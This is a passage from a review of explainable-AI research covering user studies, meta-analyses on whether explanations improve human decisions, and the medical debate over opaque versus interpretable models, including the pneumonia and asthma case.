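| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. The SMD between the fully correct maps and the 70% maps was 0.76, and for the 55% maps it was 0.87. Both are large effects. The result for the 85% maps was inconclusive, with an SMD of 0.31.

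Correctness clearly mattered here, but even with fully correct maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and many others did little better than guessing. Baer and colleagues note that earlier studies with photographs found no clear link between faithfulness and prediction, perhaps because people could recognise the objects without help. Everyone in the new study saw a heat map, so the study cannot show whether a misleading map is worse than none. Its percentages also measure overlap, so they do not indicate how well people would learn from SHAP or LIME.

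Many people felt that they understood the AI when they could barely predict it. In the group with fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 40% and 37% in the two groups with the least correct maps. People's ratings of their understanding had a weak to moderate correlation with the accuracy of their predictions when the maps were fully correct, and mostly almost no correlation when they were not. Readers' confidence would therefore be a poor way for a lender to discover that its explanations are wrong.

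Some people also predicted well without correctly stating the rule. Of the 23 who predicted well from correct maps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern, and two reported none. The 11 who didn't name the peaks and valleys may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, or learned to use the map without understanding the AI.

### Single counterfactuals and ranges

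The letter telling our applicant that debts of 32% would have got her the loan gives a point counterfactual, meaning a single altered case. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each changed input. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a study of 236 online participants, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. Other groups saw SHAP values or no explanation.

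For the first 20 houses, people saw the AI's price and estimated the true price. Errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller among those who saw intervals than among those who saw no explanation. Point counterfactuals reduced errors by about 0.12 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. These two effects are close, and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior for understanding.

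Estimating a true price is also an indirect test of understanding the AI, because people could improve by moving towards the price it showed, whether or not they knew how it worked. For the next 20 houses, people had to predict the AI's answer before they saw it, which tested their understanding more directly. No group did significantly better than any other, even though one had never seen an explanation. Intervals helped people estimate prices, but there is no evidence that they helped people predict the AI's answers.

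Earlier results on point counterfactuals are mixed. Röber and colleagues cite five studies in which these explanations improved people's measured performance and three in which they did not, with one study on both lists.

### Readers who fill in the gaps

People can also misunderstand a model by reading more into an explanation than it contains. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning, about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change with each input. The interviewers asked the same four questions about each explanation, though no single explanation answers all of them: which inputs mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, how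 the score would change if that input rose, and how the applicant could reach a higher score.

Participants generally read the information in an explanation correctly. When it did not contain the answer to a question, they rarely said so and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions. Some assumed that an input with a negative SHAP value must be too low. Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Our applicant would make that mistake if she concluded from the letter that debt was the main reason for her refusal. All nine judged importance from the size or shape of the curves, and all assumed that one applicant's curves applied to others.

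Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details that readers need to work out what they can infer from them. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help. Participants tended to keep using the one they found most intuitive and to treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often failed to correct the original misreading.

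Nine interviews are too few to show how common these mistakes are, but the same researchers then ran an online study with 316 people. Participants who saw only an explanation recognised 29% of the questions that SHAP values could not answer and 16% of those that the curves could not answer. The researchers also built a chatbot that told people why an explanation could not answer their question, then showed them one that could. In a later test without the chatbot, people who had used it recognised 66% of the unanswerable questions for SHAP values and 61% for the curves.

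These people's scores on answerable questions also rose, by about 13 points, which suggests that they had learned to read the explanations better and not just to answer "cannot tell". They spent about 16 minutes on the study, against 10 for people without a chatbot. The extra time is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because another group spent nearly as long with a chatbot that only pointed out the limits, and recognised 50% and 34%. The test measured whether people understood the explanations, not whether they could predict the model.

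Much of this improvement would not have shown up in ratings. People who used the full chatbot made far fewer mistakes than people without it, but they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. Learning what an explanation leaves out can correct people's misunderstandings without making them feel better informed.

### Fluent text and felt understanding

People may also rate their understanding higher in a study that doesn't test whether they learned anything. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 online participants seven explanatory charts and heat maps, each both alone and with a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 on a five-point scale without the text and 3.96 with it. That gain is 0.47 times the spread of individual changes. This figure is not comparable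 with the SMDs above because it compares people with themselves. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model found a slightly larger gain.

Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may have taught people to read the charts, or that it may have created an "illusion" of understanding because it sounded logical. The first interpretation is plausible, since gains were larger for people who seldom used XAI tools and for the two charts that people had found hardest. But the second could also explain this pattern, because people who struggle with a chart may be the most easily reassured by a clear paragraph beside it.

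The text that accompanied a heat map of a circuit board is a particular reason for caution. It ended by reporting that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but does not explain how the model works. This example had the largest gain in felt understanding, 0.53 points.

A better test would add a third version with equally fluent text that misdescribed the chart. If ratings rose just as much, the gain would come mostly from fluency. Asking people to predict the model's output would also show whether the accurate text had taught them anything. Until someone runs such an experiment, it remains plausible that ratings rose because people mistook fluency for insight, though there is less direct evidence for this than for their habit of filling in gaps.

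### What the successful cases share

Explanations improved people's performance on tests of understanding in some of these experiments. People predicted the two-input apartment model's outputs well when they could see its weights, LIME helped students predict the outputs of a network that used income records, and correct heat maps helped some people predict the simulated AI's outputs. In all three cases, the explanation identified a few inputs or one place on a curve, which people could use directly in the test.

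People in these experiments had also seen the model's answers on 10 to 20 practice cases. Practice alone was not enough, since Röber and colleagues gave people at least as much and found that they got no better at predicting a random forest with ten inputs. But explanations may not help without it, and a refused applicant normally gets one letter about one decision. A web page where she could change her record and see how the score changed would be closer to the conditions in which explanations have worked.

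It also seems to help if people can see the explanation when they need it. Prototypes improved predictions when students could see them beside the case, but not when students had to remember what they had learned from earlier examples, which some said was difficult.

### Short tasks, paid readers and simple models

Most participants were paid a few dollars or pounds for a short online session, and many may not have read the explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, hid an instruction inside an explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation before making their final choice.

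The participants may have read more carefully in other tasks. The hidden instruction came in the easiest one, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and Spillner and colleagues found that people took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. A borrower who has just been denied a loan has a much stronger reason to read carefully, so weak results from online studies may underestimate what she could learn from an explanation.

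The simple models may bias the results in the other direction. They included a sum of two inputs, a small neural network and a made-up rule about one peak or valley. People who struggled with these would probably find a model made of several hundred decision trees harder to understand, and the pretrained models that now lead the tabular benchmarks even harder. The experiments also tested people within a single session, so they cannot show whether people remember an explanation a month later or come to understand a model by using it daily.

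Some researchers use language models in place of participants, which makes much larger tests affordable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a study with people to check how well the models match them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can make predictions without using the explanations, so a correct prediction may not be evidence that the explanation was useful. Even a model that accurately matched the participants in these experiments would not reproduce the refused applicant's situation, because those participants were pricing apartments, classifying curves or reading about someone else's credit, and had nothing to lose if they misunderstood.

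## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers can test whether explanations improve decisions by measuring the decisions directly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, warn that testing whether people can guess a model's output may mislead researchers about how well people decide with its help. An explanation might help a loan officer decide when to follow a model's advice by exposing a mistake in it, even if she is bad at predicting the model's next output. She might also learn to predict the model perfectly without getting better at telling which borrowers will repay.

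### Three groups of loan officers

Suppose the lender randomly divides its officers into three groups and has them judge past applications, for which it already knows who repaid. The first group works alone, the second sees the model's advice, and the third sees the advice with an explanation. The groups are right on 65%, 72% and 73% of applications, respectively.

The officers who received advice with explanations beat the officers working alone by eight points, but seven of those points come from the advice. Only the comparison between the two groups with advice isolates the effect of the explanations, and those groups differ by one point. This comparison works only if the two groups otherwise see the same information. If the explanation screen also shows the model's confidence score, the extra point may come from that score.

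It also helps to know how accurate the model is by itself. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help, and in every one the AI would have done better alone. In the apartment-price experiments, which are on the list, people working alone misjudged prices by $331,000 on average, people with the model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000.

When a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no information. In a study by Lai and Tan, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and found that highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points.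 Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from persuading people to follow the AI.

To tell whether an explanation gives people insight or only persuades them, researchers have to look separately at how people respond to correct and incorrect advice from an AI system. Accepting incorrect advice is called over-reliance. An explanation that gives insight should make people accept more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice, whereas one that only persuades will make them accept more of both.

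### Beer reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that always following the AI would not be the best strategy. About 100 people in each group judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Others did the same for book reviews or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's advice also saw its confidence. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews or, for the LSAT, gave a short argument that one of the researchers had written.

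On the beer-review task, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy, g the gain in people's accuracy on right advice and h the loss on wrong advice, then

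change in overall accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × h

When the AI's advice is right in 84% of cases, a one-point gain in users' accuracy on those cases cancels a loss of more than five points on the cases where the advice is wrong. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while over-reliance rises considerably. This matters to a lender whose rare mistakes are expensive.

The team tried to fix this by showing arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the uncertain advice less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a researcher did not help significantly either. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the researcher's highlights found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

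Book reviews were an exception to the pattern of over-reliance. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw its explanation were five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. People working alone got most of those reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's blunders and learned to discount it.

### Clinicians and a biased model

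Paid volunteers judging beer reviews may not care much about answering correctly. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

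| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heat maps could have shown clinicians that the biased model was relying on the wrong parts of the image. They recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, which was not a statistically significant difference. The margin of error includes a benefit of about seven points, so the study does not prove that heat maps are useless against bias. But clinicians who relied on them for protection would still have made many more mistakes than clinicians with no AI.

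### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

Language models can now write an explanation for almost any answer, and it will usually sound reasonable. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested such explanations on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a grid. Each of 100 students solved ten hard puzzles under one of five conditions, and the AI answered four of the ten wrong. When the AI was wrong, students who read a fluent explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability that the model gave to each option.

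Each group had 20 students, so these percentages represent 13 and 30 corrections out of 80 chances. The probability group made more corrections but accepted fewer of the AI's right answers, 91 out of 120 compared with 101. Overall, it was 3.5 percentage points more accurate, at 60.5% compared with 57.0%.

The evidence for the difference in corrections is weaker than the first version of the paper suggested. That version reported the difference as highly significant, but with the same test statistic as the difference in overall accuracy, which looks like a mistake. A revision in August reports p = .055 across the conditions, just above the usual .05 threshold, and drops "persuasion paradox" from the title. The two groups also received advice from different AI models, so the display may not be the only reason for the difference.

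The gap also does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because both groups saw something besides the AI's answer. The group that saw only the answer scored 53.5%, slightly below the 57.0% scored by the group that saw explanations. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer probabilities to fluent text on these puzzles, but no good evidence that the text made decisions worse. Students also trusted the probability display most and found it clearest, which does not fit the idea that fluent text persuades people.

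The result was reversed on LSAT questions. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, and 80 students saw its answer in one of four forms.

| What students saw | Accuracy | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer with expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer with language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

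The language model's explanations helped students accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, as we would expect from explanations that give insight. Students who read them scored higher than the AI's own 60%. With 20 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a gain of 24 points over seeing the AI's answer alone is unlikely to be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues note that the LSAT model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would explain why the probabilities helped so little on that task. They also suggest that written arguments suit verbal questions better than questions about shapes.

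### Twenty-seven articles pooled

Most single experiments are too small to settle whether explanations help a little. A study with 100 people per group, like that of Bansal and colleagues, can reliably detect a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about 0.4, but it would need roughly 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.09. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) and *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) both found a benefit from an AI's predictions and none specific to its explanations. Neither result by itself is much evidence against a small benefit from explanations. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* also tested people afterwards without the AI, and they did no better than before they had used it.

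*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools results from 27 articles in which people made decisions with right and wrong answers. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by a standardized mean difference of 0.52, based on about 4,600 participants. They outperformed people who had the advice alone by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), based on about 7,700 participants.

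The last column below converts these figures into the chance that a randomly chosen loan officer from the first group is more accurate than one from the second, assuming that officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

| Comparison | SMD | Extra correct decisions per 1,000 | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 52 | 64% |
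| Advice and explanation against advice alone | 0.09 | 9 | 53% |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | 5 | 51% |

The middle row may overstate the gain. On beer reviews, the accuracy of people with AI advice had a standard deviation of only five percentage points, so an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would mean fewer than five extra correct decisions per 1,000.

The last row comes from Haag's check of study quality. A study is at high risk of bias if, for example, the researchers did not assign people to groups properly or dropped many of them from the analysis. The average benefit was 0.28 in the four high-risk studies and 0.05 in the 17 low-risk studies, and the latter was not significantly different from zero. Leaving out only the high-risk studies lowers the overall figure to 0.07, which also falls just short of significance. The best estimate is that explanations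 helped very slightly, but the results of the low-risk studies are also consistent with no benefit.

The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. The standardized mean difference was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals. A lender could not conclude from this that attributions are better than counterfactuals, especially since counterfactuals are meant to show an applicant what to change, and the experiments did not test whether they do.

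Haag's result agrees with the first such analysis, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), who had only nine articles and found no significant benefit from explanations over AI advice alone. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) puts their estimate at 0.07. Rogha's *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that their results were better for text than for tables, the format of most loan data. The two analyses share some studies, so they are not independent, but Haag's estimate is almost the same with three times as many articles.

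### People, AI and the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Combinations did better than both when people alone were better than the AI alone. In one experiment, people were right on about 81% of bird photographs and the AI on about 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

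These results did not differ significantly between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers study other things. Their comparison is less direct than Haag's because the experiments with explanations were different experiments from those without. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for instance, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

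The same weakness affects a newer result that favours explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and pool their results. AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The gain is also measured against people with no AI, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Still, the result is in the same direction as that of the LSAT experiment. Unlike a heat map, a language model's explanation often contains facts and arguments that the reader can use directly.

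### More trust, whether or not the AI deserves it

Explanations may increase trust more than they improve decisions. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196, which they call moderate, between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

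Higher trust improves decisions only if people trust the AI more when it is right. A company that wants customers to accept its product could reasonably count the correlation as a success, but a hospital could not if its doctors came to trust a biased model as much as a sound one. Atf and Lewis distinguish giving people what they need to judge a system from presenting selected facts to make them trust it, but their pooled correlation combines the two.

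### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Defenders of explainability can reply that people over-rely on AI for a sensible reason. Checking advice takes effort, and it is worth doing only when

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × cost of a wrong decision

If a lender's model is wrong about one application in five and a wrong decision costs $1,000, a check that caught every error would be worth up to $200 per application. An explanation changes this calculation only if it makes checking less work. If a list of attributions takes as long to study as the loan file, the loan officer has the same choice as before and may as well follow the model's advice.

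In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI, which sometimes chose the wrong exit. In a large maze, finding the exit unaided is slow, but checking a path the AI has drawn is quick, because a path that runs through a wall is plainly wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Over-reliance also fell when participants could earn more for a right answer. These results are good evidence that people can resist an AI that explains itself.

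The incentives in other experiments were often weak. Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. A participant who always agreed with the AI would have judged 42 of the 50 reviews correctly. Catching all eight of the AI's errors as well would have earned another $1.40.

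*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation helps people decide well only if it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that few explanations do. A path drawn through a maze lets people check that the AI found the right exit. They can also check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, which contains everything needed to answer it. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but people still have to read the review to know whether it is positive.

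An earlier experiment on recognising activities in videos also fits this account. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) found that the AI's answers alone did not significantly improve people's speed or accuracy, but answers with accurate explanations did. People did worse with inaccurate explanations than with none. Checking a whole video is slow, so people probably had more to gain from a good explanation than they would with a short review.

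### How much an explanation could have helped

Guo and colleagues propose a way to work out in advance whether an explanation could help. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of facts occurs with each outcome and always makes the best choice. They define the value of a piece of information as how much it raises this decision-maker's expected score.

An explanation is calculated from the case and the model's output, so someone who has both and reasons perfectly learns nothing from it. Explanations can help only because real people miss things. A lender that adds explanations is betting that its officers have overlooked something in the file and that the explanation will help them notice it.

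Suppose 70% of applicants repay, so an officer who approves everyone is right 70% of the time. If an ideal decision-maker who reads the files would be right 80% of the time, the files can add at most ten points of accuracy. Now suppose she sees only the decisions that the lender's officers made without explanations, and can reach 77% by using them as clues. If adding the explanations raises her accuracy to 77.5%, they contain half a point of information that the officers had not already used. The other 2.5 points are in the files, and the explanations could help with those only if they led officers to read the files better.

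Guo and colleagues made this calculation for Bansal's beer and book reviews and found that, with one exception among the book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used. People's accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that the method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment. For the fake hotel reviews, genuine explanations contained 26% to 39% of the information that people had missed, and accuracy rose.

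This criticism is useful because it means that some of the experiments could hardly have found a benefit. But it explains the successes less well. The random highlights in the hotel experiment contained no information about which reviews were fake, and accuracy still rose by seven points. The estimates also depend on how Guo and colleagues grouped similar reviews, which they had to do because no two reviews are the same. A better test would be to calculate the value of several explanations first and then see whether the ones with the highest value help people most.

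Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to let people verify the answer. An explanation may instead help people combine the advice with what they already know. A loan officer who learns that a high score depends on the applicant's four years in their current job still cannot verify that the applicant will repay. But if the officer has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close, the explanation gives her a good reason to distrust the score.

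### Explanations in general or the ones tested so far

The small average in Haag's analysis is good evidence about one kind of help, a post-hoc explanation shown next to an AI's answer while someone chooses between options. After Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average was 0.10 and the rest varied little more than chance would produce. Removing extremes always makes the remaining results look more alike, but five exclusions would not have hidden a mix of many very helpful explanations and many seriously harmful ones.

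Haag's analysis left out studies in which people estimated a quantity, such as a house price, and studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people learn for the next one. Too few studies used interpretable models to allow a comparison with post-hoc methods, so the result of 0.09 doesn't show that a loan officer would gain nothing from working with a scorecard instead of a model made of several hundred decision trees.

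Defenders can therefore reasonably argue that better explanations could help more, and the LSAT and maze results show that large effects are possible. But they can make this reply to any negative result. The idea that explanations work by making answers easier to check avoids this problem because it predicts where they should fail. Some of those failures are in areas where people most want explanations, such as lending. Nobody can check today whether a borrower will repay in three years. An explanation can reveal that the lender recorded a missed payment that never happened, or that the model overlooked a job offer, and those mistakes are worth correcting. But when the file is accurate and the loan officer knows nothing beyond it, an explanation gives her little to check, and the lender should expect at most a gain close to the small average.

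## Cases from medicine and science where accuracy stands in for explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to defend opaque models in medicine. He argues that hospitals can be right to use a model if careful tests show that it diagnoses a disease more accurately than the alternatives, even though nobody can explain how it reaches its diagnoses.

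London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand and to explain why. Medical theories are much less reliable, and doctors who trusted them have harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted that theory. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. Those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had a rationale.

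Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have cancer. A model that detects 90% of cancers finds 30 more than a readable model that detects 87%. London thinks a blanket preference for readable models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients outweighs the loss of accuracy.

This argument applies only where the readable model is less accurate. Benchmarks suggest that this is common for images but often not the case for patient records. London also asks for much more than a good score on held-out data. He wants regulators to limit each model to specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. He also wants developers to test the model on several datasets and then in trials against standard care, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards.

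### Trials instead of explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Science* in 2021. They accept interpretable models but object to post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold" for giving doctors a false impression of understanding the model. They want regulators to ask how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials of at least some riskier devices.

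At the time, most AI devices on the US market had not been through such trials. Their makers had usually shown only that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. So the comparison with aspirin and lithium is more a description of how regulators could treat medical AI than of how they treated it.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting doctors and patients ask for the model's output on altered inputs. This is hard to distinguish from the explanations they reject, because a doctor who changes a patient's age to see how the prediction changes is running a counterfactual test by hand. The test does avoid their main complaint, since it shows the model's own output rather than an approximation of it.

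*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) extends the case to law. It argues that post-hoc explanations are not unique, do not give the real reasons for a decision and so cannot guide people's plans or support judgments of blame. The objection about planning seems too strong, because our loan applicant can act on any of several true counterfactuals as long as the lender keeps the same model. The objection about blame is harder to answer, because someone deciding whether a lender treated her wrongly needs to know what the model actually used. Babic and Cohen would rather face the accuracy trade-off "head on", either by choosing an interpretable model and accepting any loss of accuracy or by choosing an opaque one and admitting that nobody can explain it.

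Babic and colleagues think accuracy matters more than interpretability for a network that detects irregular heart rhythms. For a system that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would accept a less accurate interpretable model, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also doubt that explanations can support decisions about individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, read them as accepting that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. Ghassemi and colleagues worry that a doctor looking at one explanation can often judge only by intuition whether it makes sense.

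Tests of heat maps on chest X-rays support this worry. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, although some clinics already used them for quality control. The researchers suspected that low resolution was part of the reason. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*, the maps were 14 by 14 cells, stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell therefore covers a square about 140 pixels across, which is too coarse to outline a small lesion.

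### What a trial establishes

A successful trial shows that patients did better, on average, when doctors used a particular version of a model in particular hospitals. Drug trial results usually hold up well in other hospitals, because the tablet is the same everywhere and bodies are fairly similar. A model's results also depend on the scanner, how staff record symptoms and which patients they send for tests. If a hospital replaces its scanners, the same model may in effect be doing a different task. London proposes testing a model in varied settings and continuing to audit it, which is sensible but means that a single trial shows less about a model than about a drug.

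Doctors also learn little from trials about a patient for whom the model seems wrong. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients and a doctor for 85%, they each answer yes or no, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18.5% of patients, and the model will be right in 77% of those disagreements (14.25 / 18.5). A doctor who knows only the two accuracy figures should therefore follow the model when they disagree, but she should expect it to be wrong in 23% of those cases, compared with 5% of all cases.

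She could do better if she could tell which disagreements were the model's mistakes. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations can help with this when the inputs mean something to a doctor. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, she can check whether the reading is right and whether it plausibly matters. A highlighted kidney on a scan is less useful, because she can't tell whether the model is responding to the kidney or to something else in that area.

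Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong. This is a good reason to train users and monitor models, but it supports post-hoc explanations only if they reveal faults. Radiographers learn about faults that engineers have already studied, and most explanation methods do not yet have similar research behind them.

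### Asthma in the pneumonia records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) contains the best-known warning against relying on accuracy. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another it led by about 0.02. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for patients and chose logistic regression.

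Their concern began with a less accurate method that learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

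The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowered risk. The researchers knew how to correct it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not find out what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

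Held-out accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma had received intensive care too. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with that care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% fits the held-out records well. Correcting the prediction to 20% would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit but lower its held-out accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which has 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained a GAM and a version called GA2M, which adds terms for selected pairs of inputs. They also tested the methods on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

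| Model | Type | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | Opaque | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | Interpretable | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Interpretable | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison leaves out the old neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, level with the GA2M. So on these records, interpretability did not require giving up accuracy. The readmission model is a less clear success for interpretability, since it has more than 4,000 terms. Doctors could look at the terms that mattered most for one patient, but nobody could understand the whole model.

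The GA2M's terms showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients got treatment sooner. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds heart disease and says that the old network had probably learned these patterns too. The team missed them because the rule-based method had not produced rules about them.

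London thinks the example has been misread. The model correctly predicted who would die *given the care that hospitals normally provided*, and the mistake was to use it to judge who could safely go without that care. Caruana agrees about the facts. His slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under normal care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

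They disagree about how to catch such a mistake. London would examine closely what the data can support and then test the model on the actual decision. That would probably work for asthma, since any lung doctor would ask how the patients had been treated. It is less certain to work for patterns that nobody thinks to ask about. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might reveal them, but only after some patients had been harmed, and a count of total deaths could miss the harm if the affected group was small. Reading the curves before running a trial would risk far less harm to patients.

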